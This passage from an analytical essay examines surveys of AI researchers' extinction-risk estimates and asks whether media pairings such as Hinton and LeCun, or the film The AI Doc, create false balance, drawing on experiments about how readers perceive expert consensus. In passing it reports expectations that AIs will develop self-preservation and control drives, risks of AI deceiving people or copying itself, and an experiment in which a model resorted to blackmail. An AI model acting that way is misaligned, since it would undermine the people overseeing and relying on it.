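In *FAQ* (2025), Grace gives reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that people who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. Such people are unlikely to have taken the survey to push an opinion. This supports the median more than the share giving at least 10%, because enthusiasts could raise that share without moving the median.

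Lilly suggested offering more money to a smaller sample. The team already paid $50 for about 16 minutes, and Grace said that an earlier trial with $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

### Objections to the questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) collected complaints from researchers who had received the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the society that had sent out Etzioni's question, read the survey and declined to take part. He thought many of its questions took a "doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. That objection is fair for the five-outcome question, but the three direct questions don't make that assumption, and a larger share of respondents gave at least 10% on those.

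Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking the survey because it asked about extinction without naming a mechanism. Grace answered that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the responses are still imprecise, because two people who both wrote 5% may have had different events in mind.

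Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the team had not invited authors from AI ethics conferences. Many critics in that area think talk of extinction distracts from present harms, so including them would probably have lowered the figures somewhat. Nirit Weiss-Blatt and others pointed to the survey's funders, which included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports effective altruism. Grace replied that money for such work is easy to find and that much of the funding went to paying respondents, which reduces bias. The funding may help explain why the survey asked so much about catastrophe, but it is less likely to have changed how thousands of researchers answered.

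A deeper problem is that many respondents may not have meant 5% literally. Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, guessed that they wrote it for "small chance, don't know". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this concern. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, and those who had thought more about the subject gave higher answers, with a median of 9%. Still, the median of 5% could partly reflect people who meant only "not zero". An answer of 20% or 50% is much less likely to come from someone who would otherwise say one in a million, so the share giving at least 10% is more reliable on this point.

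### Two clusters of opinion

Severin Field surveyed 111 people with AI experience, asking whether they agreed with statements rather than asking them to estimate probabilities. Field reports in the abstract that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though his table of results gives 77%. In the same table, 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These figures total 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. A person can consistently think that the public debate exaggerates the danger and that researchers should worry about it.

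Field found that answers to his statements tended to form two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", respondents thought that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution. These are roughly LeCun's and Hinton's positions, which suggests that the usual pairing of the two men reflects a real division in the field.

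But correlated answers do not show that researchers form two camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is weak enough that many people could hold a mixture of views. Only 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 35% that we can always turn them off, while 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge. His survey had the same kind of sampling problem as Grace's 2023 survey, with about a twenty-fifth as many respondents and a lower response rate.

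### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Grace wrote in 2025 that results from a fourth AI Impacts survey, carried out in 2024, were coming soon. In November 2026, Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, still used the 2023 answers when he compared experts' estimates with those of AI systems. Those answers predate three years of very fast progress. Newer panels have asked smaller, selected groups about other kinds of catastrophe.

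The most recent is the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
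|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The overall risk can't be calculated from the table without the probability of each scenario. In 2025 the institute reported a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but it corrected this after a reader objected, in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), that the survey had asked a different question. The average expert had expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to what had happened.

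The event in this table is less extreme than extinction, since nine-tenths of humanity could survive it. But unlike the AI Impacts questions, it leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The two sets of numbers are therefore not directly comparable. The institute's 2022 tournament did ask about extinction. AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause it by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%, according to Grace and colleagues.

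*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reported a much more alarming result. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts thought that if companies and governments take no further precautions, 18 of the 24 each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself, their average estimate was 21.5%.

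In this study, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so one very costly cyberattack might qualify. Environmental harm and unemployment were among the risks that stayed above 10% even with reasonable precautions. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own in later rounds. This clears up misunderstandings but makes the final answers less independent. The study is good evidence that many experts expect serious trouble from AI soon, but very weak evidence of how many expect extinction.

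### Three propositions from one survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is still the best single source on how AI researchers are divided, and the division depends on the claim. Three claims a reporter might plausibly attribute to researchers are that extinction is likely, that the chance of it is at least 10%, and that the risk deserves more research. "Extinction" here includes similarly severe disempowerment.

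For the first, let "likely" mean a probability of at least 50%. Grace and colleagues do not report how many people went that high, but other figures put a limit on it. On the basic question 47% gave at least 10%, and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Let *f* be the share who gave at least 50%. To make *f* as large as possible, suppose that all of these people said exactly 50%, that the rest of the 47% said exactly 10%, and that everyone else said zero. The mean, in percent, would then be:

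50*f* + 10(0.47 − *f*) = 40*f* + 4.7

This cannot be more than 16.2, so *f*, the share who thought extinction likely, is at most 0.29. Kauk also found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about one respondent in 20 gave 70% or more. The share who thought extinction likely was therefore between about 5% and 29%.

The 47% figure for the second proposition comes directly from the survey. For the third, the closest question was whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it has now, and 70% of the 1,329 people who answered said yes. The last two columns correct for non-response using Christiano's factor of 1.5 in each direction.

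| Proposition | Respondents who agree | If those who agree were 1.5 times likelier to reply | If they were 1.5 times less likely to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is likely | At most 29% | At most 21% | At most 38% |
| The chance is at least 10% | 47% | 37% | 57% |
| The risk deserves more research | 70% | 61% | 78% |

Large majorities reject the first proposition and accept the third. Bias in who replied could reverse either result only if it was much stronger than Christiano thought possible. Agreement on research would drop below half only if its supporters were more than 2.3 times as likely as others to take the survey.

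Researchers are split almost evenly on the second proposition. A modest bias would be enough to change which side has the majority, and so would different wording, since the share was 51% when the question mentioned inability to control AI. Lowering the probability threshold also changes the majority. On the five-outcome question, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but 58% gave at least 5%. A reporter who writes that "most researchers" see a serious risk, or that most do not, has chosen a cutoff, perhaps without noticing.

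The third proposition is the weakest, because wanting more safety research commits a person to little. The question's examples of such research included work on making AI systems easier to interpret, which someone might favor for reasons unrelated to extinction. Support for stronger measures was lower. Asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% of respondents chose slower than at present, 27% the current speed and 39% faster.

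Skeptics could cite the responses to another question, in which 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. The question did not specify whose concerns or which risks, so it could cover anything from fear of robot uprisings to Hinton's argument. But the result does show that many researchers share LeCun's complaint about the public debate, including some who would not put the danger at zero.

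### How a spread of probabilities differs from a consensus

Koehler put agreement on human-caused warming at about 97% of climate experts, based on their answers to a yes-or-no question about something that is already happening. If the 97% are right, the others are wrong, and a reader who knows the percentage knows how the field divides.

A researcher who gives human extinction a 3% chance and one who gives it 12% disagree, but both expect humanity to survive, and both may think the danger justifies a great deal of work. They count as a skeptic and a warner only if someone sets a cutoff between their estimates, such as 5% or 10%. An average can hide disagreement completely. The mean is 10% if ten researchers all say 10%, and also if nine skeptics say zero and one extreme warner says 100%.

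Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, while a long tail of much higher answers pulled the mean up to 16%. The respondents neither agreed on how large the risk is nor split into two opposing camps.

Even if every AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5%, there would be room for argument. A skeptic could truthfully report that they all thought extinction very unlikely, and a warner could truthfully report that they all saw a 1 in 20 chance of the worst thing that could ever happen. The skeptic and the warner would disagree about how much risk is tolerable, which a survey of probabilities does not measure.

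Many individual researchers are also uncertain themselves. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Climate scientists firmly agree on the cause of warming, but their answers would presumably vary in much the same way if someone asked them for the probability that it will end civilization.

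Kauk gave 241 language models the basic question from the 2023 survey, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. He thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including the published surveys, and warns that they may give chatbot users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans.

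## Whether the pairings misrepresented expert opinion

AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction range from zero to more than 70%, so any two people a reporter quotes will leave out most of the field. That alone is not false balance. A critic who makes the charge is claiming that a report made a lopsided field look evenly divided, and the full argument runs like this:

1. The warner and the skeptic answer the same question.
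2. Expert opinion on that question is lopsided.
3. The report gives the two sides parity.
4. The report does not tell the audience about the imbalance.
5. A report that gives two sides parity, and adds nothing about the experts, represents the experts as evenly divided.
6. Therefore, the report misrepresents expert opinion.

Premises 1 to 4 are the conditions of false balance. Critics rarely state premise 5, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

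### Objections to the premises

In many pairings the two people never address a common question, so a critic of the coverage has to choose one, and that choice determines whether there was a dispute. In the BBC's report of December 2014, for example, Hawking and Carpenter agreed that AI could end humanity, but neither gave a figure for how likely that was.

The choice of question also determines whether expert opinion is lopsided, which is the hardest premise to establish. A critic who picks the question after reading the story can use the 2023 AI Impacts survey to find a majority who agree with the warner that the risk deserves more research, a majority who agree with the skeptic that extinction isn't likely, or an almost even split on whether the chance is at least 10%.

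Parity is hard to establish because articles given equal space can draw unequal attention. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes a 2023 tweet by Steve Rose of the Guardian about two articles that would have counted as balanced by column inches. Rose wrote that the one on worst-case scenarios for AI had so far drawn five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios.

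Reporters cannot tell their audience about an imbalance in expert opinion that nobody has measured. In December 2014 the BBC could have cited little besides Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. This lack of data excuses reporters but does not make their coverage accurate, and it has been a poor excuse since AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016.

Equal time also need not imply equal support. People at a formal debate, such as the one between Bengio and LeCun in Toronto, know that the rules require equal time, so they have no reason to infer from it how many experts support each side. A news story has no such rule, so premise 5 is more plausible there, and most plausible when both people are experts.

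### Who gained from the pairing

Critics who accept most of the argument still disagree about which side the pairings favored. If most experts take the danger seriously, a skeptic who gets half the space looks better supported than he is. The Center for AI Safety wanted its 2023 extinction statement to create "common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who worry about the most severe risks, which implies that the organizers thought the public underestimated that number. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *Movie Review*, his 2026 essay on the documentary *The AI Doc*, writing that there is "no debate" because nobody has a good argument that there is nothing to worry about. If he is right, any report that presents the issue as a debate makes the skeptics' case look stronger than it is. But Mowshowitz was judging the arguments, and showing false balance requires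 knowing how many experts hold each view.

Weiss-Blatt holds the opposite view, that coverage favored the warners. She complained in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published by Techdirt in April 2023, that prestigious outlets were promoting scaremongering. Her main examples were a *New York Times* essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, and a *Time* essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data center. She quoted LeCun's reply that "AI doomism" was becoming hard to distinguish from an apocalyptic religion. Both essays were opinion pieces that included no opposing voice, so they are evidence of one-sided alarm, not false balance.

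Weiss-Blatt makes a stronger case in her Freethink article, where she argues that reporters quote warnings without mentioning the two overlapping movements behind many of them, effective altruism and rationality (an online community devoted to better reasoning). She also wants reporters to name the donors, such as the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. If many warners took their views from one community, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. This objection applies much better to the people journalists quote than to the field as a whole, since few respondents to the 2023 survey had a particular interest in such questions. She also tells reporters to ask who is warning, what shaped the warning and who pays for it, but a reader would want to know the same things about a skeptic who runs an AI company.

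A third view is that the pairings showed a real split. CJR took roughly this view in June 2023, arguing that experts may not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, but that reporters may have to get used to covering the question because experts are debating it. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) put the question to five experts, and three said no. Five people are far too few to measure opinion in a field, but a three-to-two split is close to what a survey would suggest, and the format let readers see that neither answer was eccentric.

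Other critics, including Weiss-Blatt, object to having two sides at all. In her Freethink article, she also attacks what she calls a "false dichotomy" between a future in which AI saves us all and one in which it kills us all. This differs slightly from the usual pairing of warners and skeptics, because a skeptic about extinction need not promise utopia. The usual pairing also has no obvious place for Gary Marcus, who doubts that AI will kill everyone but signed the call for a pause, or for someone like Emily Bender, who criticizes AI's present harms. It leaves out the many researchers who think extinction is unlikely but too probable to ignore.

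### A bridge and a hundred engineers

Critics can read the same report and disagree about which side it favored. For example, suppose 100 engineers inspect a bridge and estimate the chance that it will collapse within ten years. Eighty say about 5%, 12 say about zero and 8 say 60%. A reporter has room to quote two of them.

| Engineers quoted | What a reader would probably conclude | Whom the pair hides |
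|---|---|---|
| Zero and 60% | Experts are split between safe and doomed | The 80 who say 5% |
| Zero and 5% | The danger is small or imaginary | The 8 who expect a collapse |
| 5% and 60% | There is a danger, perhaps a grave one | The 12 who see none |
| 5% and 5% | Experts agree | All 20 dissenters |

A reporter who wants a lively story will choose the pair in the top row. If the reporter drew two names from a hat instead, the chance of getting one engineer from each extreme would be:

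2 × (12 × 8) ÷ (100 × 99) ≈ 2%

The chance of getting two who say 5% would be (80 × 79) ÷ (100 × 99), or about 64%.

After the story with the two extremes appears, one critic complains that it gave the alarmed engineer too much weight, since 92 of the 100 think the bridge will probably stand. Another complains that it gave the relaxed engineer too much weight, since 88 of the 100 think there is some real danger. Both counts are correct. The story treated the 8 alarmed engineers and the 12 relaxed ones roughly in proportion to their numbers, but it left out the other 80, who think the bridge will probably stand but see some real danger, so "false dichotomy" describes its fault better than "false balance" does.

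A fair report would quote two of the 80, preferably two who disagree about what to do. One might close the bridge at once because nobody should have to cross with those odds, while the other might keep it open and inspect it every month. Readers could easily mistake them for a warner and a skeptic, although they gave the same estimate, so the report also needs to state how many engineers are in each group (80, 12 and 8). An engineer from either extreme deserves space if she has found something the others missed, such as a cracked girder, because the report would then be quoting her for her evidence rather than as a representative of half the profession.

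AI is harder to cover than the bridge because researchers' estimates are spread out, with no group like the 80. Two people from the middle would represent only a slice of the field, so a reporter has to describe the spread of estimates.

### Musk and Zuckerberg, Hinton and LeCun

The July 2017 quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg does not satisfy premise 1 of the case for false balance unless it is read as an argument about whether AI seriously threatens humanity. Even on that reading, it does not satisfy premise 2, because the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the best evidence from the time, did not find an overwhelming majority of experts on either man's side.

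Samuelson's story in Fortune treated Musk and Zuckerberg as equal opponents and omitted the experts, so it meets the conditions on parity and silence. But neither man was an AI scientist, so readers had little reason to assume that each represented half of the researchers. The omission was a failing, but it did not misrepresent expert opinion. Vanian's follow-up was more likely to mislead readers because it made a claim about the field based on what one professor said.

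The pairing of Hinton and LeCun is a much better test. When reporters go beyond the insults, both men are answering the same question, whether people will keep control of advanced AI. Both are leading AI scientists, so giving them equal standing does suggest to readers that experts are divided.

Hinton and LeCun each speak for a large minority of experts, so premise 2 fails. Snoswell and colleagues cite Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades. In the 2023 survey, 41% of the researchers who answered about the next 100 years gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Hinton's estimate covers a shorter period, which makes him more worried than the percentage alone suggests, but his view is not a fringe one. On LeCun's side, 37% of the people in Severin Field's small survey agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their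 own. A reporter who quotes both men accurately gives a fair picture of a real disagreement, though not of the whole field.

The pairing misleads readers when a reporter overstates Hinton's view as a prediction that AI will kill everyone, which neither Hinton nor most researchers would make. It would mislead them more if an editor replaced Hinton with someone who thinks the catastrophe is almost certain, since very few researchers believe that.

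### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in US theaters on March 27, 2026, does give such a person a prominent place. Daniel Roher directed the film with Charlie Tyrell and appears in it as an expectant father who asks experts whether they would have a child now. He first interviews people who are worried about AI, including Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). After his wife tells him to find some hope, he interviews optimists. He then turns to critics of AI's present harms, such as Bender and Timnit Gebru. Near the end, he questions the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

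Skulljoy's credits page for *The AI Doc* lists 35 people, besides Roher and his wife, who appear outside archive footage. They include Bengio, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Jan Leike, who co-leads an Anthropic team that works on aligning AI with human intentions. Hinton, Musk and Zuckerberg appear only in archive footage, and LeCun is not in the credits.

In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt argued that the film does not achieve balance by putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky, whom she described as a Harry Potter fan fiction author. She also objected that the film opens with what another reviewer called a "Doom Parade" and leaves out extreme positions its speakers have taken elsewhere. For example, Connor Leahy, one of the worried speakers, has proposed a 20-year pause in AI development.

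Much of Weiss-Blatt's complaint concerns Harris, the co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. The film presents him as a moderate between the two camps and ends with his call to action. She pointed out that his organization had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for work on "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about extinction. Harris also helped start the film. In the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, the producer Daniel Kwan recalls that Harris and Raskin contacted him and his partner soon after ChatGPT came out. An Associated Press report in Newsday notes that Harris has no financial stake in the film's success, but his campaigning on the subject and his role in starting the film make him a strange choice for its neutral center.

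The comparison between Li and Yudkowsky is weaker. Li appears only in archive footage, and Weiss-Blatt doesn't report what Li thinks about extinction, so the comparison covers their credentials, not their opinions. Weiss-Blatt's description of Yudkowsky leaves out the more than two decades he has spent on AI risk. Her list of the film's "loudest voices" omits Bengio and Legg, who have the kind of standing she thinks Yudkowsky lacks.

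Weiss-Blatt also disputed three factual claims. Leahy says in the film that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI, and she answered that consumer protection, civil rights and many other laws already cover AI. Those laws mostly govern what companies do with a product, so they don't fully answer a claim about developing it. She also said that the film exaggerates how much water data centers use, and that it misrepresents an Anthropic experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail, because the researchers had tried hundreds of prompts to get that result. If she is right, the filmmakers should have caught these errors, but factual errors don't by themselves make a film falsely balanced.

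The filmmakers reply that they never wanted two sides. Ted Tremper, one of the producers, says in the same conversation that the team interviewed more than 40 people on camera and that he spoke to more than 100 others for background. He asked everyone interviewed on camera how the team might ruin the film. Some feared it would be a killer-robot movie, and others feared it would ignore the possibility that AI is mostly hype. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, Kwan says he wanted many voices so that viewers could see where they agree. In Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, Roher says that being an "apocaloptimist" means refusing to choose between apocalypse and unvarnished optimism.

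The film has at least three groups of speakers, which answers the charge of false dichotomy better than the charge of false balance, because the groups don't get equal treatment. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, at RogerEbert.com, criticizes the film for giving too little time to inequality, fake nude images and chatbots that teach people how to kill themselves. After a screening at Dartmouth College in May, a panel moved on to who builds AI, who regulates it and who benefits, according to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026).

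Reviewers disagreed about whether the film gave the main camps equal weight. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) complained that the film "lends equal credence to both sides" and so flatters chief executives with a fortune at stake. Weiss-Blatt wrote that the film gives disproportionate authority to the people spreading panic. If she is right, the film is slanted rather than falsely balanced. In a comment below her article, she accepted that the optimists had room to make their claims and objected mainly to the ending.

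Mowshowitz, who is himself worried about extinction, reported praise for the film from both ends of the debate. Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who wants faster AI development and appears among the film's optimists, called it pretty balanced in the end, and MIRI's Rob Bensinger recommended it. Such praise is poor evidence that the film represents expert opinion accurately. The engineers who said zero and 60% might both be happy with a story that quoted them at length, while the other 80 would complain.

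He also noticed that the optimists did not answer the argument that AI could cause extinction, and instead said that technology had improved life before and would do so again. Screen Daily described what Verdon and others said as a "facile sales pitch". Mowshowitz thought the film helped viewers by showing how weak the optimists' case was. But he cited the economist Robin Hanson's remark that better arguments for a low risk exist, and agreed that nobody in the film had made them.

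The film therefore fails premise 1 of the test for false balance, and it misrepresents expert opinion in two other ways. It opens with a certainty about doom that few researchers share. MIRI's *The AI Doc* (2026), a guide for people who have just seen the film, states that with present knowledge humanity cannot survive the creation of superintelligence. The film also leaves the case against that view largely to entrepreneurs and executives, although a substantial minority of researchers would make that case on technical grounds. Weiss-Blatt is right about the opening, but the weak opposition is a bigger distortion. Giving the same optimists more time would not have fixed it, though an interview with LeCun might have. Even MIRI's guide quotes him, as a skeptic who nevertheless expects human-level AI in "several years if not a decade".

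## How paired experts affect what readers believe

A pairing that misrepresents expert opinion doesn't necessarily mislead readers, because they may know that the reporter went looking for an opponent and take that into account. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested whether readers do this, mostly with articles about vaccines and climate change. Koehler's experiments used film reviews and economics, but they are the most relevant to AI because he varied how much the experts agreed.

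### Counts of experts, with and without comments

Koehler told every participant exactly how many experts held each view. Some participants also read one comment from each side, and he told them how he had picked the comments. They could have ignored the comments when judging how far the experts agreed, because they already had the count.

He ran the film study three times, with about 200 people in the first round and 300 in each of the others. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, and estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on Metacritic, a site that combines reviews. Critics had largely praised five of the films and were lukewarm or divided about the rest. Participants who also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. The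 effect sizes (*d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations) were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The effect was largest in the third round, in which participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it, but even there the error was modest. People who saw only the counts scored the good films 35.1 points higher than the mediocre ones, compared with 30.5 points for people who read opposed excerpts.

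Opposed excerpts did more to distort people's impression of the critics as a group. In the third round, Koehler also asked how much the critics generally agreed. The average rating was 3.63 with the counts alone and 2.53 with opposed excerpts. Another group, which read two moderate excerpts labeled as typical, gave 4.48. Quoting two people with moderate views can therefore make a field look more united than a bare count does. A story about the bridge that quoted two engineers who both said 5% would probably have this effect, even if it printed the number of engineers in each group.

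For the economics study, Koehler used real votes and comments from a panel of leading economists run by the University of Chicago. He analyzed answers from 393 people, each of whom saw one of four statements.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random economists give the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
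| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

He asked people for the probability that two economists chosen at random from the panel would share an opinion. The correct answer, shown in the last column, is the sum of the squares of the three shares. He also asked them to rate the level of agreement and to predict how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement, and he combined the three answers into one measure.

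Opposed comments considerably lowered perceived agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares, where the economists largely agreed. They made very little difference on automation and the minimum wage, where the economists were divided. How much a pairing misleads readers about expert opinion therefore depends on how much the experts agree. There were only two statements of each kind, so something else about the topics could explain part of the difference, but the pattern is consistent with readers taking one comment from each side as a sign of an even split.

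On the two high-agreement statements, people who read opposed comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

### What this implies for pairings about AI

The table applies Koehler's question about two random experts to AI researchers, using the three propositions from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. As before, "extinction" includes similarly severe disempowerment.

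| Proposition | Researchers who agree | Chance that two random researchers give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is likely | 5% to 29% | 59% to 90% |
| The chance is at least 10% | 47% | 50% |
| The risk deserves more research | 70% | 58% |

When people can only agree or disagree, this chance cannot fall below 50%. For human-caused warming, with 97% agreement, it is 94%.

Researchers have almost no agreement on whether the chance of extinction is at least 10%, so pairing experts who disagree on that question hides very little. Koehler's result for the minimum wage suggests that someone who reads Hinton's view alongside LeCun's will get roughly the right idea of how divided researchers are on it.

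Pairing a warner with a skeptic on whether the risk deserves more research would make the skeptics look better supported than they are. But the distortion would probably be smaller than the one Koehler measured, because 70% agreement is well below the 86% and 93% for his high-agreement statements.

The risk of misleading readers is greatest when a reporter pairs someone who says AI will probably kill everyone with someone who denies it. Between 71% and 95% of researchers reject the claim that it probably will, and at the upper end of that range they agree about as strongly as the economists did on the carbon tax. Readers would underestimate that agreement, which would help the warner. Koehler's findings therefore favor Weiss-Blatt's side when the warner predicts doom, but they favor her opponents' side when the skeptic says there is nothing worth studying.

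The film study is closer to the AI case in one way, because critics' scores vary along a scale, as researchers' probabilities do. Reading the two most extreme reviews hardly changed people's scores for the mediocre films, which in the third round averaged 53.5 with the excerpts and 53.8 without them. A reader who sees the two extremes on AI might also guess the average estimate about right but still imagine two hostile camps. However, Koehler asked about agreement among critics across all ten films, so much of the drop in perceived agreement may have come from the good films.

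### Why readers do not discount the comments

Koehler suggested several possible explanations, though he did not set out to find the cause. One is that people may overlook how the evidence was selected. In a 1980 experiment, participants watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. Even those who knew the researchers had chosen him for his unusual cruelty thought worse of prison guards in general. Similarly, a reader may know that a reporter sought out a dissenter and still assume the dissenter is typical of the profession.

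Another possibility is that two opposed comments lead readers to sort all experts into two groups. Earlier research found that when people divide possibilities into two groups, their estimates for each move toward 50%. If this is the cause, showing comments in proportion to how many experts hold each view should help readers judge the balance of expert opinion.

Conflict between experts might also make readers feel generally uncertain, and they then attribute that uncertainty to the whole field. Koehler suggested testing this by reminding people that the journalist had chosen the two experts because they disagreed. For AI, the last two explanations predict different mistakes. A reader who sorts experts into categories will believe in two camps of equal size, whereas one who reacts to the conflict may conclude that no one in the field knows anything.

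He thought it less likely that the comments merely diluted the count with useless information, since two moderate comments, which were just as useless, did not have the same effect. That evidence is rather thin, because people who read moderate comments in the second film study scored between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

### Vaccines and climate change

Other researchers used articles that look more like news and don't give readers a count. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke randomly assigned 320 undergraduates to read claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, claims for one side only, or something unrelated to health. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe, thought experts were less certain of this, and were less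 willing to vaccinate their future children.

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, repeated the design with 327 people. Again, the balanced article made readers less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more inclined to believe that experts were divided. A statistical analysis suggested that this belief accounted for the loss of certainty. The experiment cannot prove this, because people were randomly assigned the articles they read but not their beliefs about experts. The article's claims of a link could have made readers less certain directly.

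Two studies that Koehler reviewed suggest that quoting an opponent does not always create doubt. Corbett and Durfee (2004) found that readers' sense of scientific certainty changed when an article set a new result against earlier studies that had found the opposite. A comment from a disagreeing expert, the usual form of pairing, had no reliable effect. Jensen and Hurley (2012) found that opposing viewpoints in pairs of articles made one scientific issue seem less certain and another more certain.

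Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) measured the effect for climate change in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. They divided 714 Americans into five groups, four of which read a mock news article in which scientists presented evidence for human-caused warming and contrarian scientists then rejected it. Before the article, three of those four groups read a statement of the 97% consensus, an explanation of how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public, or both.

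| What people read | Average estimate of scientific consensus | Average acceptance of human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% | 3.40 |
| Balanced article | 63.5% | 3.25 |
| Consensus statement, then article | 86.1% | 3.52 |
| Explanation of false balance, then article | 70.0% | 3.46 |
| Both, then article | 83.9% | 3.53 |

The balanced article lowered readers' estimate of the scientific consensus by 5.4 points, which was only just statistically significant. People who had read no article already underestimated it by 28 points. Years of balanced coverage may have contributed to that gap, but this cannot be tested with a single article. The article had no significant effect on readers' acceptance of human-caused warming, their trust in climate scientists or their support for climate policies.

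In *When Fairness Is Flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found in three experiments that contrarian views lowered perceived consensus even when presented with a consensus view, regardless of the contrarian's expertise. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder*, Rapp suggests that people who see two seemingly equal sides may also prefer the more comforting one, reasoning that if somebody says there is no need to worry, they won't. If readers of AI news do this, pairing experts would help the skeptics even when experts are evenly split. Koehler's measures of agreement would not detect this effect.

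In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion from Imundo and Rapp. They gave three groups of about 105 Australians or online participants 16 short articles, each with a scientist's claim and another person's one-sentence objection. People trusted the scientist and believed the claim more when the objector worked in the wrong field, for example when a microbiologist rather than an evolutionary ecologist disputed a finding about birds. This matters for AI because Musk and Zuckerberg had much less expertise in it than Hinton and LeCun. Most participants paid little attention to whether the objector had a vested interest, although the students were somewhat more sensitive to it.

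The articles covered uncontroversial findings, which may be why readers paid more attention to credentials than they did on climate change. On this evidence, Pinker's dismissal of Musk's fears should sway readers less than LeCun's would, as long as the reporter mentions that Pinker is a psychologist. Mentioning that LeCun chairs an AI company might have little effect, even if it is relevant. But none of the objectors in the articles was famous, and fame could make readers overlook a lack of qualifications.

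### Does perceived consensus change people's own views?

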